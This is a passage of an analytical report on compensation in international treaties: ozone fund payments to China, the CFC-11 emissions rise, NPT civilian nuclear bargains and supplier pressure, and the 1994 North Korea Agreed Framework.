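In April 2013 the committee agreed to pay China to end its production of HCFCs by 2030. The maximum payment was $385 million according to ACHR News and UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*, and $380 million according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013). China made 92% of the HCFCs produced in developing countries, so the treaty's HCFC targets could not be met without China.

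To protect donors, the fund attached conditions to the money it paid China for closing HCFC production. China had to dismantle production lines that made HCFCs only for controlled uses. Plants that received money could not switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty does not limit. China would get $95 million over the first four years, and the fund would verify its progress before paying more. The fund would also deduct any interest China earned on the money.

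The deal also paid China to retire idle plants. This prevented China from restarting them if demand rose, though it did not cut production immediately. A country that expects such a payment has less reason to scrap spare capacity on its own.

The Chinese government estimated, using its own baseline, that the phase-out would avoid 4.3 million tonnes of HCFCs in total by 2030, equivalent to 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. On those figures, $385 million comes to about $90 per tonne of HCFCs and 5 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide. The $90 is not comparable with the $3,000 for CFCs, because the HCFC figure is based on many years of avoided production and the CFC figure on one year's output. The reports do not give China's annual HCFC output, so the price per tonne on that basis is unknown.

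### What the payments achieved

According to TEAP, the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries by December 2025. That is about $125 million a year since 1991. Agencies had completed 87% of the projects. The World Bank (2013) reports that China closed its CFC and halon production nearly three years ahead of schedule. Countries worldwide have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

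The fund accounts for only part of this. Industrialised countries paid for their own cuts, substitutes became cheaper, and the trade restrictions gave developing countries another reason to comply.

The fund's newer work on HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, has had less time to show results. The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of 91 national plans. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all countries have met their first targets. However, the early targets are fairly loose for developing countries, because their baselines include 65% of their earlier HCFC baselines. TEAP found that HFC production in both China and India was already well below the first limits, so it expected neither country to need money for closing HFC plants before 2030.

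### The CFC-11 that came back

Measurements of the atmosphere revealed the most serious failure. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked it, but its concentration in the air should have kept falling as they wore out.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used air measurements from remote stations around the world and found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a northern source. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year (plus or minus 5,000), or about 25%. Changes in how air moves through the stratosphere could have accounted for up to half of that rise. Leaks from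 old products could not easily explain the rest, so they concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) located much of the source. Frequent measurements at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan showed spikes in CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions. The researchers used weather models to work out where that air had been and what emissions would best reproduce the spikes. They found that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40–60% of the global rise. Too few stations were close enough to other possible sources to locate the rest.

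The extra emissions equalled about a seventh of the annual CFC output that the fund had paid China to end. Production was probably larger than the emissions, because foam releases CFC-11 slowly. The measurements provide no evidence that the companies that took the closure money were responsible. The problem more likely lay with small foam makers. Zhao and Ortolano reported that, in the 1990s, more than 1,000 of them in China had received nothing from the fund, and that many did not know about either the money or the restrictions. When the registered CFC plants closed, these firms had a reason to buy from unregistered ones.

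Emissions fell quickly after the findings became public. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka and colleagues (2021) estimated that global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) found that the region's emissions had returned to about their pre-2013 level by 2019.

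Governments have been slower to extend the monitoring that exposed the problem. *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (Multilateral Fund, 2026) reports that the committee decided in July 2026 to fund pilot projects. But when the treaty's members met in Kigali that November, they could not agree on arrangements for countries that would host new stations, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They also discussed a continuing gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, the by-product behind the carbon credits mentioned earlier. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, raised the concern that although developing countries have cut HCFCs faster than required, their reported production has exceeded their consumption every year since 2014 (EIA, 2025).

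### Less new money for 2027–2029

The Kigali meeting also set the fund's next budget, after negotiations that ran into the early hours of Saturday 7 November 2026. Members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which just over half is new money:

| US$ million | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions | 525.6 | 360 |
| Carried over | 428.7 | 335 |
| Interest | 10.7 | none listed |
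| Total | 965 | 695 |

New contributions fell by almost a third. They are the lowest for any three-year period since 1994, even before allowing for inflation.

The budget covers 41% to 57% of the need, which TEAP estimates at $1.230–1.692 billion, according to allAfrica. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) credits the same range to the Environmental Investigation Agency. This appears to be a mistake, because estimating the need is TEAP's job and its first estimate, in May, was a similar $1.282–1.755 billion. IISD reports that governments then gave TEAP further guidance for a supplementary report, which probably explains why the later range is lower.

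Much of the range reflects when the fund would pay. Under one schedule in TEAP's May report, the fund would spend at least $970 million on HFC work in 2027–2029, while under the other it would spend at least $702 million in those years and more later. Both total about $2.3 billion over nine years. TEAP also assumed that the 19 developing countries that had not yet ratified the Kigali Amendment would do so by 2029. If some of them delay, the fund will need less in this period.

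The cut also looks smaller when compared with past spending. If the fund carried over $335 million from a budget of $965 million, it used only about $630 million in 2024–2026, less than it will have for the next three years. In 2025, the Environmental Investigation Agency called this underspending a missed opportunity. The Ozone Secretariat describes the new budget as adequate and says it deals with the unspent money.

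But the fund's obligations are about to grow. Developing countries must cut HCFCs by 97.5% by January 2030. Most of them must also cut HFCs by 10% by 2029, while a smaller group, including India, must freeze its HFCs by 2028. By TEAP's May figures, the HCFC work would cost at least $451 million, and national ozone offices and the agencies' standing costs would take another $129 million. That would leave $115 million for HFCs, about a sixth of TEAP's lowest estimate for them. If the shortfall prevents countries from meeting their targets, they can invoke the clause on inadequate help that they won in London.

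## Civilian nuclear technology in exchange for not building weapons

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, it offers them civilian nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Unlike the ozone fund, whose committee agreed a sum for each project, the treaty has no fund and specifies no sums. Some proposals for sharing the benefits of AI borrow from the NPT's exchange.

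The treaty had 191 members in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It is much less clear that civilian technology persuaded them to join.

### What non-nuclear states give up

Under Article II, non-nuclear members may not make or acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device, or seek help in making them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. They may still build reactors. They may also build nuclear-powered submarines, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed during the negotiations that a submarine's reactor is not a weapon. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who worked on the treaty, describes this understanding in his history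 of the talks, *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999).

A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses whatever security or prestige they would have brought, as well as the civilian knowledge that a weapons programme might have produced. The treaty's technology articles address only the civilian loss. To make up for the rest, the country has to rely on its neighbours giving up nuclear weapons too, on its allies, or on separate deals like those North Korea and Ukraine later made.

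West Germany, Japan, Italy and Switzerland also objected that inspectors might hold back their industries and expose trade secrets. The negotiators responded with a clause requiring safeguards to avoid hampering members' economic or technological development. In December 1967 President Johnson also offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspections, and Britain followed. The offer weakened the complaint that only countries without nuclear weapons would bear the burden, although the IAEA has since inspected only a few plants in nuclear-weapon states, partly for lack of money.

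Timerbaev thought the commercial worries were partly a pretext. He writes that some industrial countries were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons and found it more respectable to talk about industry. If he was right, offering them civilian technology would not have met their real objection.

### Whether Article IV was a payment or a protected right

The first paragraph of Article IV says that nothing in the treaty affects members' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II. (Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons.) In the second paragraph, all members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

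The superpowers had not planned to offer much of this. Their first drafts, in 1965, had no comparable article. Their joint draft of August 1967 had one, written with the wishes of Mexico and other non-nuclear countries in mind, but it mainly protected the right to use nuclear energy and exchange information.

Mexico, Romania, Brazil and Nigeria wanted more. Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican representative, argued that nuclear powers should have a legal duty to give technical help. He said non-nuclear countries would be giving up experiments they might otherwise have carried out, so it was only just that they receive the scientific benefits of those experiments. This is an argument for compensating countries for a specific benefit they forgo. Italy went further and proposed that nuclear powers regularly hand over a certain amount of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a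 chain reaction.

The US government disliked these proposals, and the Soviet government was not enthusiastic either. But both needed other countries to sign, so they strengthened the article in January 1968 and again that spring. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the "ransom" for non-nuclear countries' agreement was getting out of control.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives countries that forgo nuclear weapons only a limited claim to civilian nuclear technology. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) recounts that negotiators rejected amendments that would have guaranteed access to particular technologies or obliged suppliers to provide fuel. Goodman, a former State Department official, adds that the United States said at the time that, in its view, the duty to facilitate exchange would not override its patent laws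 or export controls, or compel anyone to sell.

Historians disagree about whether the two sides saw this as a trade. The usual account describes a "grand bargain" in which countries gave up weapons in exchange for peaceful technology and disarmament. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) cites a study by Dane Swango, who searched the diplomatic documents and found no shared understanding that nuclear assistance was being exchanged for the promise not to build weapons. But Castañeda's argument and Seaborg's complaint show that at least some people on each side saw it as a trade.

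The record supports calling Article IV both a right and a payment, though the right is much firmer. Its first paragraph lets countries that sign keep reactors and medical isotopes, which excludes these from F, the forgone benefit in the acceptance condition, but provides no compensation. The second paragraph promises a side payment, T, without specifying the amount, who owes it or what a country can do if it never arrives. The ozone treaty's funding promise was firmer on all three points.

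### The promise of peaceful nuclear explosions

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt specifically with peaceful nuclear explosions, which American and Soviet engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for mining and digging canals. Because a device built for these purposes could also be used as a bomb, the treaty bans non-nuclear members from having one. India and Brazil objected that they should be free to build such devices for peaceful use.

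The negotiators instead offered non-nuclear countries a service. A nuclear power would carry out the explosion and keep control of the device. It would charge as little as possible, and nothing for research and development. This would have let non-nuclear countries benefit from the technology without acquiring it.

The IAEA adopted guidelines for observing peaceful nuclear explosions in 1972 and set up a unit to study them in 1974, but no country ever officially requested an explosion. The United States ended its programme in 1973, having found little economic use for the explosions. The Soviet Union carried out 124 before stopping in 1988. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, explains that conventional explosives were cheaper once the cost of cleaning up radioactive debris was included.

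A cheaper substitute made the promise worthless. Non-nuclear countries lost little, because the benefit they had forgone turned out to be worthless too. But a country that had signed mainly for Article V would have had no claim to anything in its place. The article was still on the agenda in 2026, according to conference documents collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

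### The claimed right to enrich uranium

The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, though both can produce material for weapons. Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs need, and enrichment raises the proportion. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons material by enriching the uranium further. Reprocessing carries a similar risk because it extracts plutonium from spent fuel.

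Iran and many other countries read Article IV as protecting both activities. The right to nuclear energy is "inalienable" and applies "without discrimination", and the text does not divide technologies into sensitive and ordinary ones. Some developing countries add that the first paragraph requires conformity with Articles I and II, but the second, on exchange, does not repeat this wording. They conclude that suppliers cannot withhold technology on non-proliferation grounds. Suppliers reply that this reading defeats the purpose of the treaty.

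Sokolski, who directs an American non-proliferation research centre, defends a narrow reading of Article IV. The right it grants covers only peaceful uses, and he argues that a use is not safely peaceful unless inspectors can detect a diversion in time for others to stop it. He thinks they cannot do this at fuel-making plants. Even at declared plants, he writes, inspectors lose track of many bombs' worth of material each year, and material has gone unaccounted for in Japan and Britain. He also argues that the treaty protects the *benefits* of nuclear energy, which should exclude activities that lose money. Governments quietly reinterpreted Article V once its benefits disappeared, and he sees no reason they could not do the same with Article IV.

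The negotiating record does not fully support either side. According to Goodman, the United States told other governments during the talks that the treaty did not prohibit enrichment under safeguards, and the Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. This makes it hard to argue that the treaty always prohibited enrichment. But the negotiators also rejected amendments spelling out a right to fuel-cycle technology. A member may therefore enrich uranium if it can obtain the equipment and meets its safeguards obligations, but other members may refuse to sell it that equipment.

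Goodman adds that a country can lose the presumption that its work is peaceful. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had hidden nuclear activities, and its board later found Iran in non-compliance. In his view, whether Iran may enrich uranium depends on its compliance with Articles II and III, and Article IV cannot settle the matter.

To get around the dispute, President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing should get reliable access to reactor fuel. Imported fuel would provide the electricity without the risky plants, and would have spared most countries the expense of building their own. Yet some governments suspected an attempt to take away their rights, and Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina were among those unwilling to give up the option. Imported fuel is a good substitute only if a country trusts the supplier,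 and suppliers had shown in the 1970s that they would use fuel as leverage.

### What the IAEA supplies

The most visible compensation under Article IV is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice. Much of this help is for uses other than electricity. For example, the agency helps hospitals set up radiation therapy for cancer and helps farmers by releasing insects sterilised by radiation. The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of treaty members, reports in its working papers that 146 countries have taken part, 35 of them among the least developed.

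Goodman reports that the IAEA's annual spending on this assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. He calculates that the increase is about 50% more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain.

The programme is still small. Its $156 million, divided evenly among 146 countries, would be little more than $1 million each. The ozone fund has spent a similar amount per year, but on specific conversions that its recipients had promised to make.

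Most of the programme's money comes from voluntary contributions, so recipients cannot count on a particular sum. Donors also choose to fund extra projects through schemes such as the Peaceful Uses Initiative, which the United States and Japan helped launch at the treaty's 2010 review conference.

The link to the treaty is weak because the IAEA is older than the treaty and has its own membership. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the agency but have not joined the treaty. For a country deciding whether to join, only the assistance it would not otherwise receive should count towards T. Donors have reserved some of their extra money for treaty members, but a country could get much of the rest by belonging to the IAEA alone. The agency has suspended the privileges of countries that broke their safeguards obligations, so assistance depends more on meeting those obligations than on joining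 the treaty.

Countries get most civilian nuclear technology through agreements between governments and contracts between companies, and treaty membership seems to have brought little advantage there either. O'Mahoney cites a 2009 study by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that, on average, membership either made no difference to whether a country received technology or made the country less likely to sign an agreement with a supplier.

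### Whether civilian help encourages weapons programmes

Supplying civilian nuclear technology could also undermine the restraint it is meant to encourage. In another article, *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He argued that the help lowers the cost of a weapons programme because it trains scientists and supplies equipment that can also be used for weapons.

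Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor challenged this conclusion in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), an exchange of letters with Fuhrmann. The main difficulty is establishing cause. A government that already wants a bomb has a strong reason to seek civilian agreements, which would produce the same correlation even if the help had no effect. Statistical controls for threats and wealth reduce this problem but cannot account for a government's secret intentions.

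Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that, since 1972, countries receiving IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as work on uranium or spent fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This suggests that the danger of compensating countries with nuclear technology depends on what is shared, because help with cancer treatment gives a weapons programme much less than help with reprocessing.

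Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is more reassuring about power programmes. It found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. Miller accepts that nuclear energy makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also draws outside attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and gives the country more to lose if suppliers impose sanctions.

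These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, many of which never led to a power station, while Miller compared countries with and without energy programmes. Weapons programmes are also so rare that even a large relative increase can leave the risk low. If one country in 500 would start a weapons programme in a given year, tripling the risk would make it three in 500. None of the studies shows whether the offer of technology persuaded a country to give up weapons.

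### Threatening to withhold technology

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had received civilian nuclear aid from Canada and the United States and had promised not to misuse it. Several industrial countries had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, and the test gave their sceptics an argument for waiting. O'Mahoney used declassified telegrams and meeting records to work out why Italy, Japan and South Korea nevertheless ratified within about two years.

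In 1969 President Nixon had ordered that the United States do no "arm twisting" to get other countries to ratify the treaty. Five days after the Indian test, his administration began reviewing this policy. By August, officials were discussing whether to make deliveries of nuclear materials depend on treaty membership, with Italy and Japan in mind. Canada, embarrassed by its part in India's programme, went further.

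| Country | What suppliers linked to ratification | How openly | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Canadian power reactor and research reactor | Explicit condition | 23 April 1975 |
| Italy | Canadian uranium; American fuel and export credits | Canada explicit, United States by hints | 2 May 1975 |
| Japan | American fuel, equipment and cooperation | Hints, later stated more plainly | 8 June 1976 |

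Italy wanted to expand nuclear power after the oil crisis of 1973 and hoped for American credits to finance four plants. US officials suggested that Congress might object if Italy stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March 1975 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told the Italians that he would seriously consider their request for uranium only after they ratified it. Italy tried to get the benefits without ratifying by asking for a waiver that would have brought its safeguards agreement into force anyway, but the other governments involved refused. Prime Minister Aldo Moro later told one of his ambassadors that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification.

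Suppliers can easily undermine their own threat to withhold nuclear fuel from countries that do not ratify the treaty, as the United States did with Japan. In 1972 Nixon privately advised Prime Minister Eisaku Sato to take his time over ratifying, so that China would stay unsure of Japan's intentions. Soon after the Indian test, the United States announced plans to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified. Japanese opponents of the treaty cited the sales as proof that Japan did not need to join to get fuel. The threat became credible only after Washington attached stricter conditions to those sales, the main suppliers began to coordinate their export rules, and American leaders assured Japan that they wanted it to ratify.

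Earlier scholars had attributed South Korea's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the US Congress, where a senator moved to hold up a reactor loan on 7 March 1975. But O'Mahoney found that in December 1974 the Canadian cabinet had made ratification a condition of its reactor sale. Canada's embassy in Seoul learned on 26 February that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify, more than a week before the senator acted. South Korea's secret weapons programme continued after ratification until December 1976, when American threats and a lack of technical progress led Park's government to cancel it.

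Supplier pressure was not the only influence. Italy had resolved its main dispute over inspections in 1973, and Japan was negotiating its own safeguards terms. O'Mahoney chose countries that ratified, so these cases provide little evidence of how often such threats fail. But the Italian and South Korean evidence is unusually direct, because the sequence of events fits an explanation based on supplier pressure and Moro gave the reason himself.

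The cases may also explain why Fuhrmann found so little advantage to membership. O'Mahoney points out that when a threat to cut off supplies works, the country ratifies and keeps them, so the data don't record a non-member being refused. The countries most likely to lose technology by staying out may be the ones that joined.

In 1975 Canada made its reactor sale to South Korea conditional on South Korea ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Whether this was an offer of payment or a threat of a penalty depends on the baseline. The sale was already in progress before the Indian test, so South Korea could reasonably see refusal as a loss. The condition was the important difference from Article IV, which made a general promise while suppliers went on selling to countries outside the treaty. South Korea also had few alternatives to the Canadian reactor. This kind of leverage works best on countries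 that depend on imports, which is also why a country might want its own enrichment plant.

### The exemption for India

After the Indian test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. By 1993 its members had agreed to sell reactors, fuel and other specialised items only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. The treaty already required this of its members without nuclear weapons. India had not joined the treaty and wanted to keep its weapons facilities closed to inspectors, so it could not qualify. Much like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, the rule put countries that stayed outside the treaty at a disadvantage.

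The United States began negotiating a civilian nuclear agreement with India in 2005, seven years after India's second round of nuclear weapons tests. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against nuclear exports to countries without safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, place the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and did not have to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could now buy reactors and fuel abroad, the main commercial benefit that Italy and Japan had ratified the treaty to protect.

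More of India's reactors came under inspection than before, and supporters could argue that this was a real gain from the exemption because India was never likely to disarm in order to join. For India and the countries that bargained with it, the deal may have been an improvement. But it also rewarded India for holding out, and Sokolski reports that Pakistan, Israel and North Korea asked for similar treatment. Hoel and Schneider's warning about paying outsiders applies here too.

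Members did not rush to leave the treaty, which suggests that access to nuclear trade was never the main reason most of them stayed. Few of them wanted nuclear weapons, and most gained from their neighbours' restraint. A smaller country would also have found it hard to get India's terms, because India had a large market and was strategically important to the United States. The damage was mainly to the credibility of the threat that had worked in 1975.

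### The 2026 Review Conference

Members review the treaty every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The conference held in New York in April and May 2026 ended on 22 May without one, the third in a row to fail, so it adopted nothing new on peaceful uses. The last draft had a section on the subject and, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, would have reaffirmed members' core commitments. But the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put it forward for adoption. Articles IV and V remain in force.

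The main obstacle was a sentence saying that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The dispute was partly about peaceful uses, because Iran says such attacks violate its treaty rights. The final draft kept only general language about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities.

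Viet said that no single country had blocked consensus, while the US delegate accused Iran of holding the members hostage. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer's account of the last day, suggests that other disputes could also have blocked the document. By then it was so diluted that many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether it passed.

Goodman had advised delegates before the conference to set aside arguments about rights, which he called "both bitter and pointless", and concentrate on practical help. Donors can fund this help through IAEA projects without a final document. However, earlier conferences had prompted them to give more, as in 2010, and the next conference is not due until 2031. Khotcholava (2026), writing for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in November, still listed peaceful uses among the subjects that divide the treaty's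 members.

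## Separate nuclear deals with North Korea and Ukraine

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes the same loose offer of civilian technology to every member that forgoes nuclear weapons. In 1994, North Korea and Ukraine negotiated their own terms. North Korea belonged to the treaty but had announced in 1993, during a dispute over inspections, that it would leave. Ukraine had not joined and had about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads on its territory. Both received part of their compensation in energy. The deals ended very differently, largely because North Korea could restart its reactor but Ukraine could not get its warheads back.

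### What North Korea agreed to freeze

North Korea had one working reactor, at Yongbyon, which could generate 5 megawatts of electricity. According to Hecker, Lee and Braun in *North Korea's Choice*, it could also produce about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Two more reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts, were under construction. Together they could have produced about 300 kilograms a year, enough for about 50 bombs. The small reactor was of little use as a power station, but the largest seems to have been intended mainly to generate electricity.

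The United States seriously considered using force to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, according to GlobalSecurity's *1994 Agreed Framework*. North Korea therefore stood to avoid a severe penalty, as well as gain something, when it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States on 21 October 1994.

North Korea had asked for refined oil and light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. The plutonium in their spent fuel is harder to use in weapons, and inspectors can more easily check that nobody removes it. The United States wanted to send coal and no reactors, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Power Play at the Six-Party Talks*. The two sides agreed on two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States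 also promised a formal assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

North Korea had to freeze its reactors at the start, monitored by IAEA inspectors, and oil deliveries began soon afterwards. The US Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that the agreement put off three harder steps for at least five years: dismantling the plants, inspecting suspected nuclear waste sites, and removing the used fuel rods from the country. The inspections had to come before North Korea received the key nuclear parts for the new reactors, and dismantlement would follow. This order gave each side something to withhold for most of the agreement's duration, but it also left North Korea with a reactor it could restart and fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium.

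### Who paid and what arrived

The United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to build the reactors and buy the oil. Nuclear Engineering International reported a budget of $4.6 billion for the reactors. South Korea would cover 70% of the cost, Japan would give $1 billion, and the European Union would give 75 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro). The United States, which had negotiated the deal, promised only to seek money for the oil.

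Even that proved difficult. President Clinton could sign the Agreed Framework without the Senate's consent because it was an executive agreement, but he needed Congress to fund it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. In *Senate Hearing 105-652* (1998), a senator complained that KEDO was $47 million in debt and had delivered only 152,000 tonnes of that year's oil. Congress had approved $38 million, plus another $10 million on the condition that other countries gave a similar amount. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, found that oil shipments had been irregular for the first three years because KEDO did not always have the money.

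Nearly all the oil eventually arrived. KEDO was due to have delivered a total of 3.15 million tonnes to North Korea by October 2001. KEDO's *Annual Report* (2002) shows that it had delivered about 3.10 million by the end of that year, and it delivered the rest the following February. The 560,000 tonnes it delivered in 2001 cost $91 million, and it ended the year with $34 million in unpaid oil bills.

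The reactors were much further behind. Workers began digging the foundations only in September 2001, two years before the plants were supposed to be running. North Korea contributed to the delay in April 2000 when, with no agreement on their contracts, it withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site. The main contractor later brought in some 430 workers from Uzbekistan. The reactors never produced any electricity, although contributions for them had reached about $1.6 billion by 2004, compared with about $395 million earmarked for oil, according to KEDO's accounts as given in Wikipedia's *KEDO funding*.

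### How much energy the oil replaced

The Federation of American Scientists (1996) described the oil as compensation for the energy North Korea would lose by shutting its small reactor and abandoning the two unfinished ones. Burned in power stations, 500,000 tonnes a year would supply roughly 220 megawatts of continuous electric power. This assumes that a tonne of heavy fuel oil contains about 40 gigajoules of energy and that the stations convert 35% of it to electricity, for a total of 7 million gigajoules a year.

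| Source of electricity | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| 5 MW reactor, in operation | 5 |
| Two reactors under construction | 250 |
| All three at full power | 255 |
| Promised oil, as continuous power | about 220 |
| Two promised light-water reactors | about 2,000 |

The oil thus matched what all three reactors would have produced running at full power 87% of the time. Replacing only the electricity North Korea was already getting would have taken about 11,000 tonnes a year, so nearly all of the oil compensated the country for electricity it did not yet have.

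Compensating North Korea for electricity from unfinished reactors makes sense if it would otherwise have finished them. A forgone benefit includes future gains, and China had argued similarly about refrigerators that most of its families did not yet own. North Korea's claim was also more credible than one based only on a plan, because it had started building before anyone offered to compensate it for stopping. But oil deliveries reached nearly the full rate within about a year, while the larger reactors were still under construction. On any realistic baseline, the oil more than made up for the electricity North Korea lost in the early years. If its economy was too weak to finish the reactors at all, the oil overcompensated it throughout.

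The oil was also worth less to North Korea than the calculation suggests. The Nautilus Institute reports that only one large power station could run on heavy fuel oil alone. Sulphur in the oil reportedly corroded equipment at stations designed for coal, and much of the oil ended up in trenches because North Korea could not store or burn it. KEDO's figures support part of this account. North Korea burned about 453,000 tonnes in 2001, over 100,000 tonnes less than it received, and its storage tanks were nearly full by the end of the year. KEDO had put meters in the power stations to check that the oil went only to heating and electricity. When the meters broke down, KEDO had to rely on North Korea's own figures if they looked plausible.

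A worse problem was that North Korea's grid was too small to carry the output of the promised reactors, which together would have produced about eight times as much power as the three frozen ones. North Korean engineers had advised their leaders not to accept any reactor above 400 megawatts. According to the Nautilus Institute, no Western company sold a reactor that small, and the American negotiators knew the grid was inadequate but regarded it as North Korea's problem. The payers had therefore committed billions to plants that North Korea could not have used without a new grid.

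### Why the agreement collapsed

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. North Korea later denied admitting this. The Oil & Gas Journal's *US continues North Korean fuel oil shipments* reported that the United States still allowed a shipment of 43,500 tonnes of fuel oil that month while it consulted its allies. KEDO's board then suspended deliveries from December. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted its small reactor. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

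By then each side could accuse the other of breaking the deal. The first new reactor was years late, and North Korea had secretly pursued uranium enrichment, a route to the kind of weapons material the deal was supposed to keep it from making. The delays do not fully explain the enrichment, which American officials thought had begun in the mid- or late 1990s. Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement at the State Department, has said that the United States knew about the enrichment from 1998, according to the encyclopedia entry *Agreed Framework*. If so, the Clinton administration kept supplying oil for at least two years after learning of it because it thought the freeze was still worthwhile.

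### Whether the freeze was worth the price

Supporters of the deal point out that North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. At 6 kilograms a year, the small reactor could have made about 48 kilograms in that time, enough for eight bombs. The larger reactors would have made six times that much in a single year at full output, but North Korea never finished them, even after the agreement collapsed. At 2001 prices, a full year's oil cost about $81 million, which is very little compared with a war or an arsenal of dozens of bombs.

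Critics reply that the deal rewarded a country for breaking its obligations. North Korea had violated its safeguards agreement and threatened to leave the treaty, and was then offered two large reactors on easy credit, while members that had kept the rules got far less. Other governments could conclude that starting a weapons programme would help them get a power station. North Korea also kept looking for another way to make a bomb.

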